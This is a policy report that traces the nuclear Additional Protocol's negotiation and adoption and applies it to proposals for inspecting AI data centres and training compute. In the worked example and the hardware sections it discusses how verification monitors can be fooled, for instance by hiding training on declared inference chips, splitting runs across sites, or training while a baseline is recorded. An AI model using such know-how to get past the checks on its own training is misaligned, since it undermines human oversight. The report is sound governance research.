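# What the spread of the nuclear Additional Protocol suggests for making AI inspection a universal norm

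## What is the Additional Protocol, and why was it needed?

The Additional Protocol is an agreement between a state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under it, the state tells the IAEA more about its nuclear industry than older agreements require and lets inspectors into more places. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved the model text in May 1997. By the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Several states with significant nuclear programmes have stayed out.

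AI has no comparable general norm obliging states to let outsiders check the large data centres where companies train the most capable models, or the training itself. The Additional Protocol offers a precedent for one, since most governments accepted tougher inspection of a technology with both civilian and military uses. They did so mainly because the older inspections had failed in Iraq, and most of the protocol's contents respond to the particular ways those inspections failed.

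### The treaty and its inspectors

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) agree to pursue disarmament, while all other members give up nuclear weapons and expect access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange. Hibbs (2012), in *The Unspectacular Future of the IAEA Additional Protocol*, calls this the treaty's "grand bargain" and reports that many developing countries think the other side has not kept it.

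Members without nuclear weapons must also accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. The treaty left the details open, and a committee of IAEA members worked them out between June 1970 and March 1971. All the comprehensive safeguards agreements that NPT members have concluded since then follow the committee's model, called INFCIRC/153 after its document number.

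Such an agreement works much like a financial audit. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it holds and records what comes in and goes out. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample the material and compare their results with the state's records. The negotiators focused on material because they considered it the main obstacle to building a bomb. They also limited inspectors' access and time. On routine visits, inspectors could go only to "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA had agreed in advance. Routine inspections of a reactor were limited to fifty inspector-days a year, and a facility with very little material could receive at most one routine visit a year.

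This worked for its narrow purpose. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history funded by the US Department of Energy, finds no significant diversion of nuclear material under an NPT safeguards agreement. The problem was undeclared material. The IAEA had the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards covered all nuclear material in a country, but in practice inspectors looked at what the state had declared. According to *Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), a paper from the verification research centre VERTIC, the reasoning at the time was that a secret programme would have to draw on the declared one and would show up there as missing material or a misused plant. Also, nobody had yet developed procedures for finding a programme that was secret from the start.

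### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and IAEA inspectors visited it regularly. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors far wider powers there, and they found a large nuclear weapons programme that they had missed for years.

Iraq had hidden part of its nuclear programme at the Tuwaitha research centre, a site inspectors already visited. It had declared two research reactors and a fuel fabrication laboratory there. In other buildings at the site, which inspectors had no routine right to enter, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium, converted uranium into the forms needed for enrichment, and built and run machines that enrich uranium with magnets. Iraq also had larger plants at undeclared sites around the country.

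Iraq broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material. What is more awkward for the designers of the system is how much of the programme Iraq could hide without breaking anything, as Rosenthal and colleagues show in some detail:

- Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate from its own ore. The concentrate was not yet pure enough to trigger the accounting rules, so the IAEA heard nothing about where it was or how much there was.
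- A state had to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Several large plants were well advanced in construction and Iraq did not yet owe the IAEA a word about them.
- Workshops that made and tested centrifuge parts handled no nuclear material, which put them outside the agreement.
- Foreign companies sold Iraq specialised nuclear equipment, and their governments had no duty to tell the IAEA.

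Meanwhile Iraq properly declared the uranium concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and left it alone. The old assumption was wrong because the secret programme had its own supply of uranium and did not need to take any from the declared one.

The IAEA did have one stronger power, the special inspection, which let it ask to see places beyond the agreed ones when its information was inadequate. But officials had come to regard this as a confrontational step that needed a compelling case. Before the war, at least one government already suspected Tarmiya, a site where Iraq was enriching uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have done much with that suspicion, because a special inspection would have required far stronger evidence.

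North Korea soon tested that power. In 1992 it declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant, and analysis of the dust pointed to several campaigns. American satellite images then showed two disguised structures that looked like waste stores. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and threatened to leave the NPT, and the Board reported it to the Security Council. Under the older agreement, inspectors could catch a false declaration but could not find out how much plutonium there was. It probably helped that the suspect activity had all taken place at or beside declared facilities, unlike the activity at Iraq's remote plants.

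Inspections went better in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991. The government let inspectors go wherever they thought necessary, disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and allowed interviews with the people who had worked on them. The IAEA found no sign that the country's inventory was incomplete. It seemed that inspectors with enough access could provide useful evidence that a country had no undeclared nuclear material.

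### Six years to a new agreement

The IAEA's staff brought their first proposals to the Board in November 1991. Measures that fell within the agency's existing powers moved quickly. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the right to special inspections but said it expected them only on "rare occasions", and later that year states agreed to hand over the designs of new plants much earlier. The remaining proposals went into Programme 93+2, a staff project that began in 1993 and had two years to test new methods and estimate their cost. It ran field trials of environmental sampling in twelve countries. Some governments were uneasy, and India's delegate worried about "police on the prowl".

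In March 1995 the Board declared that safeguards should verify that states' declarations are both correct and complete. It put off deciding which measures this would require and on what legal basis. States disagreed about the legal basis, in particular whether the IAEA's duty to look for undeclared material gave it the right to whatever access it needed. On a generous reading it did, because an agreement should be interpreted in light of its purpose. Spain leaned this way and suggested that the Board might issue a declaration interpreting the existing agreements. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. France, speaking for the European Union, held that measures beyond the existing agreements needed an explicit and voluntary commitment from each state.

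The IAEA's own staff were cautious. They pointed out that each safeguards agreement has two parties, so the agency could not reinterpret it alone, and that informal permission was a poor foundation because a state could withdraw it. Outside experts debated the same question. According to VERTIC, some thought the special inspection clauses were sufficient and the IAEA only had to start using them. Others wanted standard reporting and standard procedures for everyone, and they prevailed. The staff separated the measures the IAEA already had authority to take, such as sampling at declared sites, from those that needed a new legal instrument.

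According to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, there was surprisingly little debate over the choice of a new instrument, in part because it avoided a long dispute about the IAEA's existing powers. But they conclude that when governments put the wider powers in a separate agreement, they weakened the argument, politically and perhaps also legally, that the IAEA had held those powers all along.

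The dispute had not fully ended by 2014. Arms Control Law's blog post *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) used this same record to argue against Laura Rockwood, formerly the IAEA's chief safeguards lawyer, over whether the agency may investigate undeclared material in a state that has only the older, comprehensive agreement. The Board's March 1995 statement concerned comprehensive agreements themselves, so it seems to settle that finding such material is one of their aims, but it does not settle where inspectors may go.

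A committee open to all IAEA members negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997, and the Board approved it unchanged on 15 May. Some proposals were dropped before or during the talks, including requirements for states to report trade in dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and to describe the commercial and military premises near their nuclear sites. Brazil had objected that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and that a broad rule would open all of them to inspection.

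### What the protocol contains

The model text, INFCIRC/540, begins with the "expanded declaration". A state must submit most of it within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it every May. Its requirements seem to address the gaps in the older rules that Iraq exposed. A state must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. It must give the location and capacity of its uranium mines, and report larger stocks of uranium too impure for the older rules. It must list government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved, and factories that make items such as centrifuge rotor tubes. It must also report exports of specialised nuclear equipment every quarter and set out its nuclear plans for the next ten years. For sensitive private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information.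 Negotiators chose this wording for governments whose laws gave them limited power over private firms.

The Additional Protocol also gives the IAEA complementary access, the right to visit places that routine inspections do not reach. The IAEA may not use it "mechanistically or systematically" to check the whole declaration. What inspectors may ask for depends on the place.

| Place | Ground for a visit | If the state cannot provide access |
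|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site; mines; declared stocks of impure or exempted material | A selective check that nothing undeclared is there | No alternative: the state must let inspectors in |
| Decommissioned facilities | To confirm that they are out of use | No alternative: the state must let inspectors in |
| Other declared places, such as centrifuge workshops and research laboratories | A question about the declaration, or an inconsistency in it | The state must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
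| Anywhere else that the IAEA names | The same, and inspectors must begin with environmental samples | The state must try to offer a nearby location or other means |

Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, in writing and with reasons. If they are already on a site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This rule addresses the problem at Tuwaitha, because an inspector at a declared reactor can now ask to see the building across the road that same morning. Visits take place in working hours, and the state's officials may accompany inspectors if they do not delay them. The state may also request "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or knowledge useful to a bomb-maker, provided that inspectors can still do enough to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is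 there.

Environmental sampling means collecting air, water, soil, vegetation or surface wipes and testing them for traces of nuclear work. The IAEA first used wipes in Iraq, where laboratories analysed individual particles, and the method proved very good at revealing undeclared activity near where the sample was taken. At a location that appears in no declaration, inspectors may at first only take samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results do not resolve the question. The protocol also allows sampling over wide areas, but the IAEA may not request it until the Board has approved the method.

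The IAEA uses all this to assess each state every year. Where the evidence allows, it draws what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, with no sign of undeclared activity. For a state without the protocol, it can conclude only that the declared material is in peaceful use.

South Korea offers some evidence that the new powers matter. From 1994, Hibbs writes, other governments passed the IAEA information about South Korean research into enriching uranium with lasers, and a sample taken in 1997 contained plutonium particles. South Korea denied any undeclared work for nearly a decade and turned down an informal request to see the laser equipment. It began applying the protocol in February 2004. Six months later the IAEA reported to the Board that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring either. Because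 the IAEA had suspected South Korea long before the protocol applied there, the case is little evidence of whether the protocol would uncover a programme that no one had noticed. It does suggest that the IAEA can learn more with a legal right to information and access than by asking informally.

The protocol falls well short of allowing inspection at any time and in any place, because inspectors need grounds for access, must give notice, and are subject to managed access. Military sites are not exempt, and the IAEA has sometimes asked to visit them and been let in. The larger limit is that a protocol legally binds only a state that has brought it into force, and signing is not enough. Iran signed in 2003, applied the protocol for a time without bringing it into force, and then stopped. The five nuclear-weapon states have their own protocols, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation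 Studies' 2024 factsheet, *Additional Protocol*, describes as varying significantly from the model.

### Correct and complete

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything it should. Iraq's account of its imported uranium was correct. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites and measuring what they find. Completeness is harder to test because no one can search a whole country. The IAEA has to infer it by comparing what a state says with trade reports, satellite images and dust samples, and asking about any discrepancies.

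An AI inspection norm would face the same two problems. Suppose a state declares a data centre, the number of specialised chips in it and the models a company has trained there. Inspectors could count the chips and compare the company's records with the declaration. They would still not know whether the state had a second data centre, or whether the company had used the declared chips for a training run it left off the list. Nuclear negotiators had rules for checking declarations by 1971, but they took another 26 years to agree on powers to look for undeclared activity, and did so only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Governments that began AI inspection with declared sites alone, which is surely easier to agree on, would start roughly where the IAEA was in 1971.

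## What could inspectors check in AI computing and training?

Under an AI inspection norm, a state would tell outsiders where its large data centres are, how many specialised chips they hold and what those chips have been used for, and then let inspectors check. Some of this checking could start with ordinary equipment. Inspectors can visit a building, count chips, put up cameras, read an electricity meter and interview staff. Establishing what the chips were computing is much harder, especially if the government may be cheating and the company's models and code have to stay secret, and most of the tools for doing so are still designs.

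*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly from the research organisation RAND, divides the task much as nuclear inspectors do. AI inspectors would test whether a declaration is correct by checking that a model came from the training the company described, and that the model, its data and its code meet the rules. They would test whether the declaration is complete by looking for unreported use of known data centres and for hidden or scattered stocks of chips. Completeness is harder to check for AI than for uranium, because the same declared machines can do permitted work one day and forbidden work the next. The scheme covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, so most universities and smaller firms would fall outside it.

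How much inspectors need to know also depends on the rule. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, compares a ban on training with a limit on it. Under a ban, inspectors need only confirm that chips are doing inference (running finished models to answer users). A limit would let some training continue, but inspectors would have to measure that training, which is arguably harder.

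### Why proposals count compute

Most of these proposals start from compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models or the amount of calculation they perform. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons. The most capable models need compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are easier to detect than data or algorithms. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Compute comes in units that inspectors can count. Finally, few companies have enough of it, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board also acknowledges that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, so compute is partly a substitute for properties inspectors would rather measure.

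The EU's AI Act already puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that policies in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures companies report about themselves, with no independent technical check.

In this scheme, compute is a countable proxy for what governments fear, as nuclear material is in safeguards. It is a worse proxy because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a company needs for a model of a given ability, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors might prove a state had obeyed a compute limit even if nobody had shown that the limit makes people safer.

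### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, which they call layers. Each could in principle be enough on its own, so if one fails, the others could still work.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Everyone must trust the suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
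| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around each chip |
| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total use, and inspectors re-run samples of the declared work to see whether it adds up | Re-runs need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected, non-public channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
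| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence with their own agencies | Other countries cannot easily check it |

The staff and intelligence layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. For the technical layers, the paper offers a plausible answer to every problem it identifies, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. But according to the paper, a state could probably get round these layers until engineers make substantial progress. The framework is therefore a good research plan, but not proof that AI inspection works.

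In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) start from three things governments might want to verify: where the chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the results of a model's safety tests are genuine. They think physical inspections to locate chips could begin at once. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They would track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, since the supply chain is narrow and a covert site may be hard to find. Chips could also report their own location, which might become a condition of export.

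One of the more promising ideas for ruling out a large training run is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. If inspectors limited each group of 128 chips to a low-bandwidth link to the outside, the group could still serve users but would be nearly useless in a large training run. This would probably take only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

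In a safety test, one side has a secret model to protect and the other may have secret questions. Some recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which isolates a program from the machine's owner. The two sides could agree on the test code, run it on such a chip, and see only the result. But a well-resourced state might be able to break the chip's protections, and safety tests themselves are at an early stage.

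Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of their methods need years of research before inspectors can use them. But they also observe that access can often substitute for technology, because inspectors who can walk around and ask questions need fewer sophisticated devices. The technical problem is hard largely because rivals will not want to grant that access.

### A worked example

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 identical AI chips and reports how it used them over 90 days. The figures here are invented. Each chip provides 24 chip-hours a day, so the state has to account for 43.2 million chip-hours.

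| Declared use | Chips and time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 12,000 for 60 days | 17.3 million |
| Answering users | 8,000 for 90 days | 17.3 million |
| Idle | 12,000 for 30 days | 8.6 million |

Inspectors first check the inventory by counting the chips, comparing their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records and reviewing camera footage for chips leaving the building. If they found 22,000 chips, the declaration would be 4.3 million chip-hours short.

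If the chip count is right, inspectors next check the electricity meter. If a working chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and an idle one draws 0.4, the declaration implies about 51.8 million kilowatt-hours. The meter shows 60.5 million, which is what the site would have used if the chips declared idle had worked all month. But the gap would also disappear if working chips at this site drew 1.65 kilowatts, so inspectors need to measure power use there before they accuse anyone.

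Inspectors can also check the number of operations in the training report. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the declared run should total about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company reports only 1.5 × 10²⁵, either the chips ran inefficiently or they spent some of the time on something else. The 8.6 million "idle" chip-hours could have supplied another 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough on their own to take an undeclared model past the EU's threshold.

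Inspectors would ask AI companies for logs of their computing work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists what the logs might record for each research job: its owner, the type of chip, the time window, the chip-hours, and the code and data. Inspectors could choose some jobs at random, repeat parts of them on a computer both sides trust, and check whether the results match. In this procedure, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of its work, inspectors verify it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

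Dean and Larsen estimate that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies have strong reasons to cheat, though this figure does not come from a trial. At the imaginary site, 6% would be 2.6 million chip-hours. That is too little for a run above the EU threshold, but such a run could be hidden by splitting it across three sites like this one.

The sums might also balance while the company trained a forbidden model on the 8,000 chips that were supposedly answering users. The inventory would match, and the site's electricity use might look normal. These checks also wouldn't reveal a second data centre. For the same reason, Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants auditors of AI companies to look for hidden compute as well as check declared compute.

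### Borrowing the IAEA's tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and sorts them by the source of their information: the state's own reports, the agency's inspections, or other material such as news and tips from other governments. Krawec then looks for an AI counterpart to each tool, both for compute and for model development. He rates these counterparts, taking into account how complex they would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want them, and how soon they could start.

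Krawec examines three of the tools in detail. Twice a day, an IAEA database collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, tags them by country and facility, and passes them to analysts to confirm or discard. An AI version could track model releases, patents and chip shipments. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any state or company.

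Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states already tell the IAEA more than they must, for example about trade in uranium concentrate. AI companies similarly publish "system cards", which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could add summaries of compute use or announce outside audits. The companies would have to be willing, though Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might help.

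Under a hardware inventory, companies or data centre operators would confidentially list their chips, servers, storage, networking and cooling equipment. The inventory is modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that each facility gives the IAEA. It rates low, and no international body has the power to demand such a list.

These are one researcher's judgements about the near term, and they seem reasonable. The more feasible measures tend to provide less valuable evidence. A public database contains only what has already come out, and a voluntary report contains only what the company chose to include, while an inventory lets inspectors count the chips themselves. The inventory is rated low on feasibility mainly because there is no legal duty to let inspectors in. Technology is less of an obstacle, since Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips immediately.

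### The missing dust

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists environmental sampling, which can expose undeclared nuclear work, among the strengths that make the IAEA a model for governing AI. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) objects that an inspector could not tell from anything physical in a data centre whether past computations were permitted or prohibited. Rost (2026) extends the objection to the models themselves in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. Inspectors can count centrifuges or measure the proportions of uranium isotopes, but they have no equivalent measure of AI capabilities. Tests can reveal that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

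A computation has physical effects while it runs, so the objection about computations is too strong. One such effect is the electric current a chip draws. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU, the type of chip behind most AI work, while it idled, ran inference or trained. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to data from idling and inference, then used it to flag readings that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, a continuous monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

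The same monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. With a separate monitor on each of 20,000 chips, that rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms an hour. A rate based on one alarm is uncertain, and inspectors could respond only when many chips raise alarms at once, but the result may not hold for a whole data centre. The monitor also relies on an initial recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making that recording, the monitor can treat training as normal and later miss it.

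AI training leaves no lasting trace like the dust from nuclear work, which let the IAEA contradict North Korea's account of its past plutonium production. An inspector who arrives after a training run has only what people and machines have kept, such as logs, electricity bills, staff memories, and saved intermediate versions of the model, which can be used to repeat parts of the training. AI inspection would therefore need continuous recording, and it would probably reveal little about what a country had done before it joined the inspection system.

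Rost's point about capabilities is still valid. Inspectors who check only compute and training do not have to address it, but they also cannot say how dangerous a model is.

### Civilian industry and secrets

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and when civilian industry depends on it. AI meets both conditions. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring it, but the same chip can train either a military model or a shopping assistant. The data centre around it may also hold the work of many customers unconnected to either.

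*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare in advance any training run above a set size, operators would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and request access when something looked wrong. Access that reassures one side may also expose the other's secrets. If the parties limit access to protect those secrets, doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use it to demand more access. Better AI analysis would help inspectors detect more violations, but it would also let them infer more about everything else.

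Technology may not settle how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspection.

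This is a harder case than most of what the IAEA does. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), criticises AI writers for often conflating two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian programmes inside a state are civilian. Arms control partners check each other's compliance with negotiated limits, sometimes on military forces. Daley's agreement is closer to arms control, so evidence from the Additional Protocol applies to it only in part.

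Large data centres, however, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. At the rate assumed in the worked example, 20,000 busy chips would draw 28 megawatts. Daley counts data centres and their power supplies as visible infrastructure, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. This answers only part of the objection, because a heat image cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and Scher and Thiergart warn that a state might spread one training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Visibility helps inspectors find large concentrations of compute but not determine what they are used for, which is one more reason to track the chips from the factory.

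### What exists in 2026

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who used which chips and for how long, and site operators meter their power. In published tests, software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those tests took place in cooperative settings, and researchers had not systematically tried to fool the software. Kimpson's experiment, seven months later, tested deliberate disguise, but on a much smaller scale.

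Claims about tamper-proof counters inside chips rest on design papers. Ansari cites assessments that no working prototype exists, and that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the counters and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor mounted beside an existing chip, which they forecast engineers could design and test in under two years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record all traffic between a data centre's clusters and the outside world for later checking.

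Cryptographic proofs would let anyone confirm that a computation ran as claimed without trusting the hardware. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the main problem is how much extra computation they require. Isolated computing modes and replaying saved stages of training require less, but the first depends on trust in the chip's maker and the second gives only statistical confidence.

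Experts disagree widely about when hardware checks could work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who disclaims expertise, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. This conclusion fits the rest of the evidence.

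More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss sensors, cryptographic proofs, repeated computation and other methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account from FAR.AI, which co-hosted the meeting. Panda expects the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons, but recommends preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely.

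The history of the Additional Protocol supports that advice. The IAEA had tested environmental sampling before the negotiations, so governments could include it in the text. They left wide-area sampling for the Board to approve later. An AI agreement could likewise start with chip counts and site visits, and include a clause that allows new sensors once they pass agreed tests.

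## How quickly did the protocol spread, and who stayed out?

The Additional Protocol spread fairly quickly for about fifteen years and slowly since. By late 2026, at least 146 states had it in force. Those still outside include ten states that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons. The record raises two problems for AI inspection. Most computing power is in very few countries, so an agreement with many members might cover little of it. AI is also changing much faster than governments usually ratify agreements.

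### The record since 1997

Most figures below come from the dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which lists every state's position at the end of 2024. The June 2025 row comes from the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The last row adds Guinea and Somalia, based on the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which welcomed their entry that year.

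| Date | All states with the protocol in force | Of these, states with comprehensive safeguards agreements |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 1 | 1 |
| End of 2000 | at least 11 | at least 11 |
| End of 2004 | at least 51 | at least 49 |
| End of 2008 | at least 83 | at least 80 |
| April 2012 | 115 | 110 |
| End of 2020 | 136 | 130 |
| End of 2024 | 143 | 137 |
| June 2025 | 144 | 138 |
| Late 2026 | at least 146 | at least 140 |

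The figures in the early rows are minimums because the list dates Britain and thirteen newer EU members by their current arrangements, and several of them had an earlier protocol. The two columns have differed by six since India joined in 2014, because the right-hand column leaves out India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Their protocols are narrower than everyone else's, so the right-hand column better shows how far a demanding inspection norm has spread.

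Australia was the first state to bring the protocol into force, in December 1997. The largest jump came on 30 April 2004, when the protocol took effect in fourteen EU members, five and a half years after they had signed it. Between the end of 2004 and April 2012, roughly seven to nine states joined each year. Since then, just over two a year have joined, and most of the recent ones have little or no nuclear industry: Cabo Verde, Guinea-Bissau, Sao Tome and Principe, Timor-Leste, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

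### Signing, applying, and earning the conclusion

A government that says it has accepted the protocol may be at any of three stages. First the IAEA's Board approves a text for the state, and then the state signs it. The protocol becomes binding only when it enters into force, usually after the state's parliament has agreed. At the end of 2024, the Board had approved protocols for 156 states, 155 had signed and 143 had brought them into force.

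The time between signing the protocol and its entry into force varies widely. New Zealand's took effect on the day it signed, while the United States took more than ten years and Timor-Leste almost fifteen. Tunisia, Malaysia and Belarus all signed in 2005 and have still not brought it into force. A count of signatures would have included these three countries for two decades, even though inspections under the protocol never had a legal basis there.

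The broader conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, comes later still. By June 2026, according to the European Union, the IAEA had drawn it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63. So only a little over half of the states that had accepted the full protocol had received the assurance it was meant to provide. The total was also 75 in the IAEA's report on its work in 2024. Morocco first received the conclusion that year, thirteen years after its protocol took effect.

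A state can also lose the conclusion through no fault of its own. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept inspectors from some of the material Ukraine had declared, although they found nothing to suggest a weapons programme.

An AI agreement would probably have a similar lag. Even a cooperative government would have to pass laws, train officials and prepare an inventory, and inspectors would then need time to learn what normal activity in that country looks like. Counting members on the day they sign would greatly overstate the system's progress.

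### Why governments joined

One motive for accepting the protocol is to reassure other countries. Any government that accepts it takes on paperwork and some inconvenient visits, but one with a secret programme also risks exposure, so accepting is a fairly believable signal of peaceful intent. Libya signed in March 2004, a few months after renouncing its weapons programme, when it clearly needed other countries to believe it. The signal is weaker when a state signs without bringing the protocol into force, and it means little from a state with no nuclear industry in which to hide a programme.

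American pressure is another explanation. *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (Gibbons 2022) argues that states accept the rules against nuclear proliferation largely because the United States promotes them, and that this promotion works best on states already closely tied to the American-led order. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022), a review of the book, describes the methods. American diplomats start with routine requests, which take little effort. If those fail, the president may raise the matter with the other country's leader, or the United States may offer help with civilian nuclear power or threaten to withhold other aid.

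Gibbons tests the argument on three countries that the United States urged to adopt the protocol. Japan and Indonesia agreed and Egypt did not. Japan depends on American protection, has a very large nuclear power industry and pays close attention to what Washington wants. Indonesia is less closely tied to the United States, but it hoped to develop nuclear power. Egypt had joined the NPT and had long received American attention, yet it has consistently rejected the protocol.

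Closeness to Washington may help explain whether a state joined, but it doesn't explain the timing. Indonesia's protocol took effect in September 1999, on the day it signed, and Japan's followed in December, even though Japan was much closer to the United States. The EU members, most of them also US allies, didn't bring theirs into force until 2004, and the United States didn't until 2009.

A government's ties to Washington are also hard to separate from its security interests, because a government that looks to the United States for protection or aid may be acting on both. In a 2023 review of the book, Herzog accepts that Washington did far more than Moscow to spread the protocol. But he points out that when Japan and Egypt joined the NPT, Japan received stronger American defence assurances and Egypt wanted American military aid.

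The protocol had a powerful sponsor that wanted every country to adopt it and kept a specialised bureaucracy working on that through several presidencies. If Gibbons is even partly right, an AI inspection norm would need similar support. That would be awkward, because the most likely sponsor is also the country with the most AI activity to inspect.

### Outreach to states that lacked staff

Many small states had no particular objection to the protocol. Their foreign ministries may have one or two people covering all of arms control, and a protocol on uranium mines and centrifuge workshops is understandably not their first priority. According to Shaw, Gibbons found little interest in it across much of the developing world.

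The IAEA has tried to help. UNIDIR's *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023) mentions a 2007 seminar in Vienna for states that had no safeguards agreement. Under a plan of action that the agency keeps up to date, its staff and other governments offer legal and technical advice. Between July 2024 and June 2025 they visited Sierra Leone, took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands, and met diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna. Guinea, which had signed its protocol in 2011, brought it into force the year after this outreach.

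For a small administration, much of the work comes after joining, when officials have to prepare the declarations. Since 2020 the IAEA has run a programme called COMPASS, which trains and equips the national offices responsible for nuclear accounting. Its 2024 round covered Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana.

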